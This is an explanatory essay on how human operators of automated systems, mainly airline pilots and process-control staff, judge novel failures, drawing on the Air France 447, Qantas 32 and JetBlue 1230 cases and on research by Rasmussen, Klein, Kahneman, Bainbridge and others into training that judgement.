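# Training operators to judge well when automated systems fail in ways no procedure covers

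## What operators do when no procedure fits

An operator runs or supervises an automated system and is expected to step in when it fails. Airline pilots, control-room staff in power stations, missile crews, and people who oversee AI systems at work are all operators. In an emergency they rely mostly on procedures, which are written steps for situations that somebody foresaw. Occasionally they face a novel situation, one that no available procedure fits and that they have never specifically practised. The outcome then depends on their judgement. Psychologists and engineers have studied for more than forty years how that judgement works and whether training can improve it. Some of their best material comes from aviation, because flight recorders preserve to the second what a crew said and did.

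### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people aboard. The captain had just gone to rest and left two copilots at the controls. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), reconstructs the flight's last minutes.

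At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes whose air pressure gives the aircraft its speed readings, and the readings no longer agreed. The automatic thrust disconnected too, and the flight controls dropped into a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer keep a pilot from stalling the aircraft. (A stall in this sense has nothing to do with the engines. The wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the cure is to lower the nose.)

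The copilot in the right seat took manual control. The aircraft was rolling, and he corrected with large movements of the sidestick, but he also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in ten seconds. His colleague correctly said "we've lost the speeds", then read out the messages on the screen that lists failures, in no clear order. None of them indicated that airspeed was the problem. Meanwhile the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed as it climbed. The colleague noticed the climb and asked for a descent. The copilot lowered the nose, but not enough.

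The speed display on the left side was wrong for 29 seconds in total. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. Neither man mentioned it. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain came back, a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still high. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone aboard died.

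A procedure for unreliable airspeed did exist, and all three pilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous fifteen months. They had practised it at take-off, in a scenario that produced no failure messages. At cruising height, as messages filled the screen, neither copilot called for it. The BEA compared seventeen similar events on other flights and found that those crews rarely called for the procedure either, and that many of them thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the rest of what they saw. The accident therefore can't be put down to two unusually poor pilots. A procedure covered their situation, but the situation was new to them because it did not look like what they had practised.

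### Qantas 32 and JetBlue 1230

Seventeen months later, another crew had the opposite problem of too many procedures. On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 had just left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. As the aircraft passed 7,000 feet, the crew heard two nearly simultaneous bangs and then saw indications that the No. 2 engine had failed, according to the summary of the investigators' preliminary report reprinted by Centre for Aviation, an industry news service. The engine's rotor had burst. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the debris significantly damaged the aircraft's structure and systems. The bureau singled out the electrical and hydraulic systems when it announced the report.

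On an Airbus, most failures that the computers detect bring up a message listing actions for the crew. This works well for one fault or a few related ones. But nobody can write procedures in advance for the particular mix of faults that flying metal fragments cause, and actions that make sense for each fault alone may not make sense together.

The ATSB found that the QF32 crew completed the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" before landing safely back at Changi, and Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* (2010) drew attention to how systematic they had been. In his memoir *QF32* (2012), the captain, Richard de Crespigny, wrote that as the list of failures grew, he stopped asking what had broken and asked what still worked, then used the answer to picture the simplest aircraft he could fly. A memoir is weaker evidence than a flight recorder,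 and a pilot may tidy up his reasoning in hindsight. But the two accounts are consistent. The crew worked through the required actions, and the captain judged them against his mental picture of the aircraft. He also had help that the two copilots of flight 447 lacked, because QF32 had five flight crew aboard.

In one recent failure, the crew had almost nothing to do. On 30 October 2025 JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down. The French authority's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and links it to a probable switchover between the computers that drive the elevators and ailerons. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the records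 of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants still suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

Airbus's first assessment pointed to the software design of those computers. The European regulator, EASA, and the US FAA issued emergency directives within a month, and airlines had to ground many jets to change the software, as FlightGlobal reported in *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. The cause is still not settled. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) still called the malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the airframe. The NTSB's investigation was still open in August 2026.

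The autopilot on JetBlue 1230 corrected the fault within seconds, so the event does not show whether the pilots had the right training or would have judged well. It does show that the A320, in airline service since the 1980s, could still produce a failure serious enough for regulators to act overnight. EASA's directive also requires airlines to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft. Such amendments come after a failure, so the first crew to face it flies without them.

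### Skill, rule and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied control rooms, gave the field its basic vocabulary in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), which distinguishes three levels at which people control their actions.

Skill-based behaviour is practised action that runs without conscious attention, such as holding the wings level. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation for which they have a stored rule, from a manual or from habit, and applies it. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits. The person has to state a goal, reason from a mental model (an understanding of how the parts of the system affect one another) and test a plan mentally before acting on it. A person can use the same instrument at every level. A pilot may respond to a falling speed reading with small corrections, take it as a sign to run a certain checklist,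 or try to work out what could make it fall.

The BEA used nearly the same division to analyse flight 447 and described what each level requires. An automatic response requires a very specific stimulus, and applying a rule requires recognising that its conditions hold. Reasoning from knowledge may require people to discard their understanding of the situation and form a new one, which is slow and takes attention they need for flying.

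All three levels failed on flight 447. Taking manual control was the right reflex, but the pilot's stick movements were far too large for high altitude, where neither copilot had ever trained in manual handling. The crew never recalled the rule for unreliable airspeed. The BEA thinks the crew may have recalled a different rule, full thrust with the nose at about 12.5 degrees, which is a sound response to a stall warning just after take-off but a disastrous one at 37,000 feet. At the level of knowledge, a crew that understood how an aircraft trades speed for height would have known to descend early. Air France's aeronautical manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, and the pilots had been taught the theory, but the BEA took the climb as a likely sign that they had not absorbed it.

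### Deciding by recognition

Rasmussen's scheme leaves something out, or at least leaves it underdescribed. Experienced people often act fast and well in situations for which nobody gave them a rule, and they show no sign of reasoning from first principles. The American psychologist Gary Klein ran into this in the 1980s, when he and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews. He had expected them to compare at least a couple of options. Mostly they told him that they had compared nothing; they saw what sort of fire it was and knew what to do. His recognition-primed decision model, which he set out for general readers in *Sources of Power* (1998), describes the sequence:

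1. The operator notices cues.
2. The cues match a familiar type of situation.
3. Recognising the type brings expectations about what should happen next, along with a sense of what matters and an action that usually works.
4. The operator runs that one action through in imagination. If it would go wrong, the operator adjusts it or takes up the next that comes to mind, without ever setting options side by side.
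5. The operator acts, and watches whether the expectations hold.

In this literature, intuition means the fast judgement in the second and third steps. It deserves trust only where the person has learned reliable patterns from experience.

Klein's best-known case shows why the expectations matter. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, but it did not die down as a kitchen fire should. The living room was too hot, and the fire was oddly quiet for so much heat. The lieutenant could not say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor they had been standing on collapsed because the main fire was in the basement.

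Klein's team gathered this evidence mostly by interviewing people after the event about decisions they had lived through. Such interviews can show that experts seldom compare options, but they are poor evidence of how often recognition leads experts to a wrong decision.

Recognition starts from a pattern, much of which the operator could not put into words, whereas a procedure starts from a stated condition, such as a particular message or a reading past a limit. Two trained people ought to agree on whether that condition holds. Recognition and procedure differ more when something unexpected happens. A checklist has branches only for the outcomes its writer foresaw, so a person who simply follows it has no instruction for any other outcome and tends to carry on down the page. In Klein's sequence, an operator whose expectation fails returns to the second step and asks again what kind of situation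 this is.

Rule-following and recognition also fail in different ways. Rule-following fails when nobody notices that a rule's condition is met, or when somebody applies a good rule where its condition is not met. Recognition fails when a situation superficially resembles a familiar type and the person explains away whatever does not match. Flight 447 may also be an example of this. The BEA considers that the pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. The airflow was noisy, the airframe was shaking, and an arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration. He said "I have the impression we have speed", brought the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. On the A330 that kind of shaking occurs only near a stall, but the copilots' theoretical training had associated it with excessive speed too. If the BEA's reading is right, the pilot recognised a pattern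 as Klein describes, but part of that pattern was false because of his training.

### Surprise, and the search for an explanation

Surprise is the reaction to an event that contradicts what someone expected. Startle is a brief bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, and a loud bang can startle even a person who knew it was coming. Either can disrupt what an operator does next. The BEA writes of a "startle effect" when the autopilot disconnected, and the alarm that went with it was abrupt. But startle passes quickly, and the crew's confusion lasted until the end of the flight. That confusion fits the definition of surprise much better, because their expectation had failed and they found nothing to replace it.

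When no procedure fits, operators have to look for an explanation that fits what they observe, a process called sensemaking. *A Data-Frame Theory of Sensemaking* (Klein, Phillips, Rall and Peluso, 2007) calls the explanation a person currently holds a frame, which might be a diagnosis, a story of how things got this way, or a map. People use the frame to decide which of the available readings count as data, and the data can in turn undermine the frame. When that happens, a person may extend the frame to cover the new facts, defend it by dismissing them, compare it with a rival, or drop it and look for another. Choosing among these responses is hard because instruments do give false readings, so defending the frame can be reasonable.

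The copilots of flight 447 had begun to form a good frame when they said that the speeds were gone. But messages kept coming, all caused by that one fault, and the BEA thinks the crew may have taken them for additional failures and inferred a much more complicated breakdown. The captain was in a worse position to understand the situation because he had not seen the climb, and when he returned the aircraft was passing close to the height at which he had left it.

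The stall warning was also misleading to anyone who tested an explanation by acting on it. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and the warning stopped. Several times the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, which made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped. A person who assumes that an alarm stops when the danger passes would have learned, wrongly, to pull up.

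Some experts are much better than others at building a new frame. *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), by the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, offers an explanation that distinguishes routine experts from adaptive ones. Routine experts are fast and accurate as long as conditions stay much the same, and under those conditions they may be impossible to tell apart from adaptive experts. Adaptive experts also know why their methods work, so they can alter a method or invent one when conditions change.

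Hatano and Inagaki also suggested that people become adaptive experts when their work naturally varies, when they can experiment without serious consequences for mistakes, and when their colleagues value understanding as well as prompt results. An airliner in cruise offers little variation, and its pilots cannot experiment with passengers aboard, for example by stalling the aircraft to learn how it feels. If operators of dangerous systems are to become adaptive experts, they will have to do most of that learning away from the job.

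### What automation leaves for people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate because they regard human operators as slow and unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that are too difficult or ill-defined for the designers to specify. Operators must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

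The same step also takes away the operator's preparation. People keep manual skills by using them, and they learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing what happens. An operator who only monitors does neither. Later research has measured how far such skills fade, and the record of the pilot flying on flight 447 illustrates the problem. He had 2,936 flight hours in total. In his last six months he had flown 368 hours and made 16 landings, or one for every 23 hours in the air, and most of the rest was presumably cruise under autopilot. Those hours counted as experience in his logbook, but they had given him very little practice at what he had to do at 2:10:05.

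Bainbridge concluded that the more reliable the automation is, the more an organisation may have to spend on training its operators. She also found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the control room for their intelligence.

The JetBlue 1230 case is a fair objection to part of this argument. On that flight, the automation dealt with a flight-control fault within seconds, and designers can continue to automate cases that operators now handle. But some cases will still be left to operators, and these will be rarer and stranger than before.

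In Klein's account, fast judgement rests on patterns that people learn from experience, but Bainbridge points out that automation leaves people the cases they have experienced least, and they have no experience at all of a truly novel situation. Experience can still help in a novel situation, because parts of it may be familiar. Most of what the crew of flight 447 needed to know was not new: how to fly without a speed reading, how thin the margins are at high altitude, and how to get out of a stall. They had never met the combination, or the noise around it. The fire lieutenant got his crew out without ever recognising the situation he was in, having noticed only that it was not behaving like the one he had expected.

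## Choosing which judgements to train

Airline pilots spend only a few days a year in a simulator, so training planners have to choose which judgements to practise there. Practice improves some judgements but leaves others as poor as before, even as the people making them grow more confident.

### When a fast judgement deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to supply valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree about most things and were surprised to find that they didn't. Klein admired experts, having spent years studying people like fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments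 in which intuitive judgement failed.

Cue validity is how reliably a sign the operator can observe indicates a particular system state or outcome. A building about to collapse very likely gives early signs, as does a newborn about to fall ill with an infection. Public information is unlikely to show where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on it. So an experienced fire commander's hunch about a floor deserves more trust than an equally experienced trader's hunch about a stock. A cue can be valid without being certain. Good poker players lose many hands, even though their choices improve their odds.

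Hours of practice alone do not meet the second condition. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, review research in which people stopped improving once their practice no longer challenged them. Somebody who plays 10,000 hours of tennis against beginners will not become a master, and long cruises under autopilot also lack challenge.

Even people who meet both conditions for one judgement may not meet them for another. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule among professionals. A training planner therefore has to assess an operator's expertise separately for each judgement.

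Asking operators which of their judgements they feel sure about will not help either. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and each time he felt sure he knew how well the candidate would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and several weak signs can be very consistent with each other. They may have been on flight 447, if the pilot flying did believe that the aircraft was going too fast. According to Larrick and Feiler, when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

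### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also be quick, clear and wrong. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in *Educating Intuition* (2001) to introduce "wicked" learning environments, in which feedback is missing or misleading. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and prompt.

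Hogarth later made the distinction more exact in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. A learning environment is kind when the information people learn from closely matches the information they will have when they apply what they learned, and wicked when the two don't match.

By that definition, the crew of flight 447 had learned about unreliable airspeed in a wicked environment, because their simulator practice was so unlike the real event. The stall warning stopped when the pilot pulled up, which was misleading feedback like the typhoid doctor's.

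Instructors have little control over feedback in a real cockpit, but in the simulator they can tell a trainee at once whether a judgement was right and present cues as the real aircraft does. *The Two Settings* offers some support for this approach, reporting that people judged probabilities better when the learning environment was structured to be kind. But instructors can't match practice to a novel failure, because nobody knows in advance what it will look like.

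### Failures that nobody has practised

Taken strictly, Kahneman and Klein's conditions seem to rule out trained intuition in the situations where operators are most on their own, because nobody has learned the cues to a failure that has never happened or practised responding to it.

How much this matters depends partly on how often crews meet failures without a checklist. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviewed accidents, incidents and observations of ordinary flights. Observers recorded a malfunction as a threat on 20% of the ordinary flights. Malfunctions were a threat in over half of the major incidents, and investigators named them as a factor in 15% of the accidents. The group interpreted the incidents as cases in which pilots had contained the problem. But the incidents and accidents came from separate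 collections, so the figures cannot show how often pilots succeed.

The designers had not anticipated some of these failures, so crews had no checklist or defined procedure for them. In many such incidents the pilots relied on their knowledge, flying skills and general airmanship. Some of the people the group interviewed worried that these failures were becoming more common, because avionics that used to work separately now depend on one another and manufacturers find it harder to test every combination. The group did not offer a count to support this impression.

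Airlines also told the group that some training programmes dealt poorly with partial failures and uncertain situations. The group itself found that pilots manage malfunctions successfully in normal operations, but that gaps in their knowledge of the aircraft's systems are a particular concern when no checklist exists or the checklist only partly applies. It recommended that the industry develop guidance for malfunctions that have no specific procedure.

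The objection from novelty holds for such a failure as a whole, but it is much weaker for the parts. The working group's example was training pilots to use attitude and power when sensors fail. At a given weight and height, a certain nose angle and thrust setting produce a roughly known speed. That remains true whether ice or insects have blocked the probes, and whatever messages appear on the screen. A pilot who knows this relation thoroughly has a valid cue and a usable response in a failure he has never seen. The group thought this training could be very effective, but it cited no trial.

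Noticing that something is wrong also requires less knowledge than working out what it is. An operator who knows the normal pattern well can notice an anomaly even if she hasn't learned the pattern she would need to identify the fault. Ordinary work gives her thousands of hours to learn what is normal. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a mark of real expertise, and cite physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis.

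Kahneman and Klein think experts can learn to spot anomalies, even though people are bad at telling their good hunches from their bad ones. They explain that an expert who spots an anomaly has detected a broken pattern in the outside world. Judging whether a hunch is sound requires detecting patterns in one's own thinking, which even experts seem to do badly. The evidence about anomalies is thin. Most of it describes how good diagnosticians think, and Kahneman and Klein cite no trial comparing people who were taught to notice anomalies with people who were not.

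The reply to the objection does not hold when a failure breaks the familiar relations themselves. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports had suffered unexpected damage. However experienced they were, they had no basis for judging how long that building would stand. Similarly, an aircraft with a damaged wing may no longer reach its usual speed at the usual attitude and thrust. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar effect in chess, where masters who glance at a position from a real game remember it much better than novices do but have no advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

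Noticing can fail too, because a fault may leave no visible trace, for instance when two sensors agree on the same wrong value. What counts as normal may also shift, as it can when a developer updates an AI model that people supervise. And an operator who has noticed an anomaly still has to decide what to do. Klein's fire lieutenant could act on unease alone because he could safely get everyone out, whereas a crew at 37,000 feet cannot leave the aircraft. Training in noticing is therefore likely to help most where instructors can pair it with a holding action that is safe under most explanations of the anomaly, such as flying a known attitude and thrust while the crew thinks.

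### Finding out what experienced operators notice

Trainers have to identify these cues before they can teach them, but experts are poor at listing the cues they use. People lose track of a skill's steps as it becomes automatic, and Larrick and Feiler report that experts' accounts of their own strategies are often incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. Cognitive task analysis is a family of semi-structured interview methods for getting round this problem.

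Its best-known success came from a neonatal intensive care unit, where nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked how they could tell, the nurses at first could not say. When asked about specific infants, they described a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

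Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues had developed in their work with firefighters. In the version that *Working Minds* (Crandall, Klein and Hoffman, 2006) describes, the interviewer and the expert go through a single incident four times. The incident might be one in which a control-room operator shut down a pump two minutes before the first alarm.

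1. *Incident.* The operator chooses an event in which his own judgement made a difference, and tells it from beginning to end. The interviewer mostly listens.
2. *Timeline.* The interviewer tells the story back. Together they put the events in order, fill the gaps, and mark the moments when the operator's understanding changed or when he could have acted differently.
3. *Cues and expectations.* At each of those moments the interviewer asks what the operator saw, heard or felt, what he took it to mean, and what he expected to happen next. Perhaps the flow reading was normal but the pump sounded rough, and he expected the pressure to start wandering.
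4. *What if.* The interviewer changes the story. What would a novice have missed at this point, or done instead? What if the pressure had stayed steady?

The question about the novice is the most useful for a training planner, because the answer includes both a cue and the mistake someone makes when they miss it.

These interviews rely on memory. An operator who knows how the event ended may remember the pump as sounding rougher than it did. Kahneman and Klein accept that decision makers cannot be expected to explain their decisions accurately, and they treat the interviews as a basis for inference. People also choose incidents they remember, often ones that went well, and cannot recount occasions when they failed to notice anything. Even an accurately remembered cue may be worthless. If the pump sounds rough every Monday, the noise predicts very little, and the interviewer would not learn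 this from one incident. Where the plant keeps logs or recordings, the planner can count how often the cue appears when nothing is wrong.

The work with the nurses partly provided such a check. A follow-up confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and led to an instructional programme that spread widely in the profession. Kahneman and Klein do not report a measured effect on patients, and wide use alone does not show that the programme saved infants.

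The choice of experts matters too. Researchers often choose experts by their reputation among colleagues. Larrick and Feiler warn that a person can have a good reputation and reason coherently without performing well, and give the example of an eloquent astrologer. They prefer people who repeatedly get better results than others, but where failures are rare, hardly anyone has a long enough record to show that.

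How an instructor uses the cues depends on the learner's experience. In one experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of everything visible in the photographs, or from a list followed by the photograph. Reading the list first made junior doctors more accurate, presumably because it drew their attention to features they would have overlooked, but it made experienced doctors less accurate. A checklist of expert cues may therefore help new operators and hinder experienced ones.

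Records of what crews do can supplement what they remember. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) traced the strategies crews used as unexpected events unfolded. Good performance was associated with moving frequently and regularly between levels of control, which range from moment-to-moment flying up to setting goals.

### What airline pilots said about surprises

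The critical decision method examines a few incidents in detail, but a planner also needs a broader picture of where to look. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022) tried to provide one in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, an FAA-funded study. They interviewed 50 US air carrier pilots by video for about an hour each. The pilots had been flying for 25 years on average, and all of the first ten and many of the other forty were instructors or evaluators. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, so the sample may lean towards people with an interest in training.

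When the pilots described their two most surprising events, they most often named failures of aircraft systems such as engines, hydraulics or landing gear. Environmental events, such as icing or another aircraft's wake, came next, followed by the behaviour of crew members or passengers. Pilots mentioned trouble with computers and avionics less often. That is a little odd given the working group's concerns about automation, but pilots can only report surprises they noticed.

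Their strategies were mostly familiar. Many cited "aviate, navigate, communicate", the old rule that pilots should fly the aircraft first, then work out where to go, and only then talk to anyone. They followed checklists and drew on the whole team, including people outside the cockpit. Some spoke of "winding the clock", which means slowing down to think before acting.

Where no procedure existed, or the checklist was wrong or incomplete, the pilots said they adapted procedures they knew, reasoned from their knowledge of the systems, or drew on similar past events. One pilot, who had experienced an electrical fire before, diagnosed smoke as coming from one. Relying on recognition in this way risks a wrong diagnosis, since smoke has other sources. When asked what guidance was missing, the pilots mentioned general guidance more often than guidance on any aircraft system. This fits the working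 group's recommendation of nine years earlier.

The pilots also thought that pilots handle unexpected events well. They were highly confident of a good outcome in a list of situations that included loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that began the Flight 447 accident. Their scores on questionnaires about their own flexibility and self-belief were mostly near the top of the scale. By Kahneman and Klein's argument, none of this is evidence that they would do well.

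Cruit and colleagues stressed that they had collected pilots' reports and had not measured performance. They judged the results insufficient to recommend any training for testing, and called for simulator studies and a cognitive task analysis of the chosen scenarios. The project's next report, *Human-in-the-Loop Method to Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses* (2022), is a guide to running such studies, with advice on what to measure.

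### Sorting four judgements

A planner can rate each candidate judgement for cue validity, speed of feedback and chances to practise. The table gives rough, illustrative ratings for four judgements that a copilot on a long-haul airliner might have to make. An airline would want its own instructors and engineers to debate the ratings, and would check them against flight data where it could.

| Judgement | Cue validity | Feedback | Chances to practise | Best handled by |
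|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the speed, nose angle and thrust fit together? | High | Within seconds | Many, in the simulator and on ordinary flights | Intuition training |
| Several systems have failed. What still works, and should we land now or prepare first? | Mixed | Slow and often unclear | Few, and each one different | Deliberate analysis |
| An engine has failed on the take-off run. Stop or continue? | High, once the crew has calculated the limit | Within seconds | Almost none in service, regular in the simulator | A written rule |
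| The stall warning has stopped. Is the danger over? | Poor at very low measured speeds | Immediate but misleading | Almost none | Redesign of the system |

Judging whether speed, nose angle and thrust are consistent meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Pilots can learn which values normally go together by watching them on every ordinary flight. In the simulator, an instructor can falsify one value and tell trainees straight away whether they judged correctly. The instructor should also include runs in which nothing is wrong, because trainees who learn to suspect every reading will raise false alarms.

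A multiple failure like QF32's is different because no crew will see that combination of damage often enough to learn it as a pattern, although the captain could draw on valid knowledge of each system. Training can still teach crews to list what works, ask what each option would require, look for the fact that would rule it out, and treat a strong feeling about the right answer as a reason to check it. This takes time, so the crew first needs to keep the aircraft stable.

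A crew has no time to deliberate during the take-off run. Whether it should stop after an engine failure depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, which a pilot can't combine by feel at 150 miles an hour. So the crew calculates a decision speed beforehand, above which it does not try to stop for an engine failure. Practice then trains the crew to follow the rule promptly. However, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots sometimes depart from standard procedures, in part because nothing bad seems to happen when they do. In Hogarth's terms, that is a wicked environment, so an airline has to monitor whether crews still follow the rule.

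Practice cannot make the stall warning a valid cue. Engineers would have to change it so that its silence means what people naturally take it to mean. Until they do, the airline can tell its crews in writing that the cue is misleading and explain why the warning stops.

Redesign sometimes means handing a judgement to a machine. Kahneman and Klein observe that algorithms clearly outperform people when cues are very weak, because people cannot detect them or use them consistently, and when cues are nearly perfect, because people's attention lapses. But to build such an algorithm, a designer needs to know which variables matter, and needs a body of similar cases and some assurance that changing conditions will not make the algorithm obsolete. A novel failure has no body of similar cases. Designers can automate the responses to its familiar parts, as they had on JetBlue 1230, but someone in the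 cockpit will still have to work out what those parts mean together.

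## Teaching how the system works

To work out what several failures mean together, a crew needs a mental model of the aircraft. According to *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985), such a model lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. Someone with that model ought to handle an unfamiliar fault better than someone who has only learned procedures. Researchers began testing this idea on simulated industrial plants in the 1970s, and their results have been mixed.

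### Theory against rules

In a typical experiment, people learn to run a simulated plant, practise on some faults, and are then tested on new ones. Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan reported an early one in *Diagnosis of Plant Failures from a Control Panel* (1977). One group of trainees learned a theory of how the plant worked, another learned diagnostic rules, and a third learned neither. On new faults, the group with the rules did best, and theory alone gave no clear advantage.

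Later researchers have counted this as evidence for procedures over principles, although the rules were not procedures for particular faults. As Shepherd described the approach in *Training process control skills* (1992), an operator learns five to ten rules of thumb that link symptoms to types of fault. The first is to scan the display for where the disturbance probably started, usually near the symptoms furthest upstream. The next is to check whether the controls there are working properly. If they are, a high level in a vessel and a low flow in the pipe leading out of it indicate a blockage.

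None of these rules is specific to a particular pump or valve, so an operator can use them on a fault that nobody has listed. But they require some theory. An operator who doesn't know which way the product flows, or whether some of it loops back, cannot tell which symptom is furthest upstream.

In an experiment by Patrick and Haines (1988), people who had heard a "technical story" about how the plant's components worked did better on new faults than people who had learned diagnostic rules, and equally well on familiar ones. But the story helped only with new faults of a type the trainees had already practised. Neither group could solve faults of a different type.

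*The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) found no advantage in teaching principles. Participants ran PLANT, a simulation in which fluid moves through tanks joined by valves, and tried to keep production up while diagnosing failures. All four groups received minimal instructions. One received nothing more, one also received operating procedures, one received the principles of how the plant's variables affect one another, and one received both. A written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things. Yet they did not differ in how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, although the groups with procedures kept the plant more stable.

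### A cabin running out of control

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, looked more closely at how people used their knowledge. The study used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within safe limits, and each of these variables affects the others. When a controller or valve fails, the operator has to find the fault, order a repair and perhaps take manual control.

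Twenty-five people from the University of Hull, mostly engineering and science students, trained in two groups for about six hours. Both groups practised the same faults and had the same fault-finding guide. Instructors told the 13 people in the procedure group to follow the guide. If anyone asked how the subsystems interacted, the instructors repeated that following the guide was the most efficient method. The 12 people in the system group had to predict the symptoms of each fault and then explain what had happened, and the instructors challenged wrong explanations.

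The test included faults the operators had practised, new faults of the same general type, and harder faults for which the obvious remedy was unavailable. In one of the harder faults, the cooler, the temperature control panel and the repair facility all failed. An operator could still cool the cabin by letting in more liquid nitrogen, but only if they knew that it lowers the temperature.

The researchers analysed results from the 17 people who returned for a second test eight months later. In the first test, the system group knew more about the hardest faults, scoring 2.6 out of 6 against 0.7. The table shows how much of the time each group let a variable drift out of its safe range.

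| Type of fault | System group | Procedure group |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| New, same general type | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| New, obvious remedy unavailable | 12.4% | 13.3% |

The researchers had predicted that procedures would work better for practised faults and system knowledge for new ones. The results fit this pattern but were not statistically significant, though with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It is harder to dismiss how little the better knowledge helped on the hardest faults, where it should have mattered most.

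Sauer and colleagues found a likely reason in the records of people's actions. People in the system group made 1.59 control actions a minute on those faults, against 0.47 in the procedure group. They switched more subsystems to manual than they could manage, and sometimes intervened without good reason. The researchers suspected overconfidence but had not measured it.

Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, reported a clearer advantage for system training. Over three hours of testing, with noise during the middle hour, the system group controlled the cabin better, especially when the faults were unfamiliar or complex. The procedure group did better on lower-priority tasks, and the noise disturbed it less.

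The later result is probably not an independent replication, because the two papers seem to analyse largely the same people. The first session in the 2000 study also lasted three hours, with noise in the middle hour, and the researchers said they were publishing the effects of noise separately. The earlier paper seems to use only the first hour and only the people who came back. The later result is still encouraging, but the group was small and the benefit came with a drawback. Hockey and colleagues concluded that training should develop skill in using both procedures and system knowledge.

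### General rules have costs too

If general rules contain theory in a usable form, adding a few to ordinary procedure training might give operators the benefits of both theory and procedures. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues tried this in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (2008) with 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, using the same spacecraft simulation.

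All 39 trainees received about four hours of training in procedures. For 25 minutes of that time, 19 learned six general rules while the other 20 heard about astronaut recruitment. Some rules were about diagnosis ("Beware confusing one fault state with another!") and others about control ("Take action even if the situation is unfamiliar!"). A week later the trainees took a 70-minute test, with the rules on cards, posters and a projector screen.

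The rules improved diagnosis of new faults, with trainees who had them getting 44% wrong, against 58% in the other group. They also did better on practised faults. But they controlled the cabin worse during complex faults, when variables were outside their limits 21.6% of the time, against 16.3% for trainees without the rules. The gap was smaller on new faults of a familiar type, and less convincing because scores varied so much within each group. The trainees with rules also reported more fatigue, and they understood the system no better than the others.

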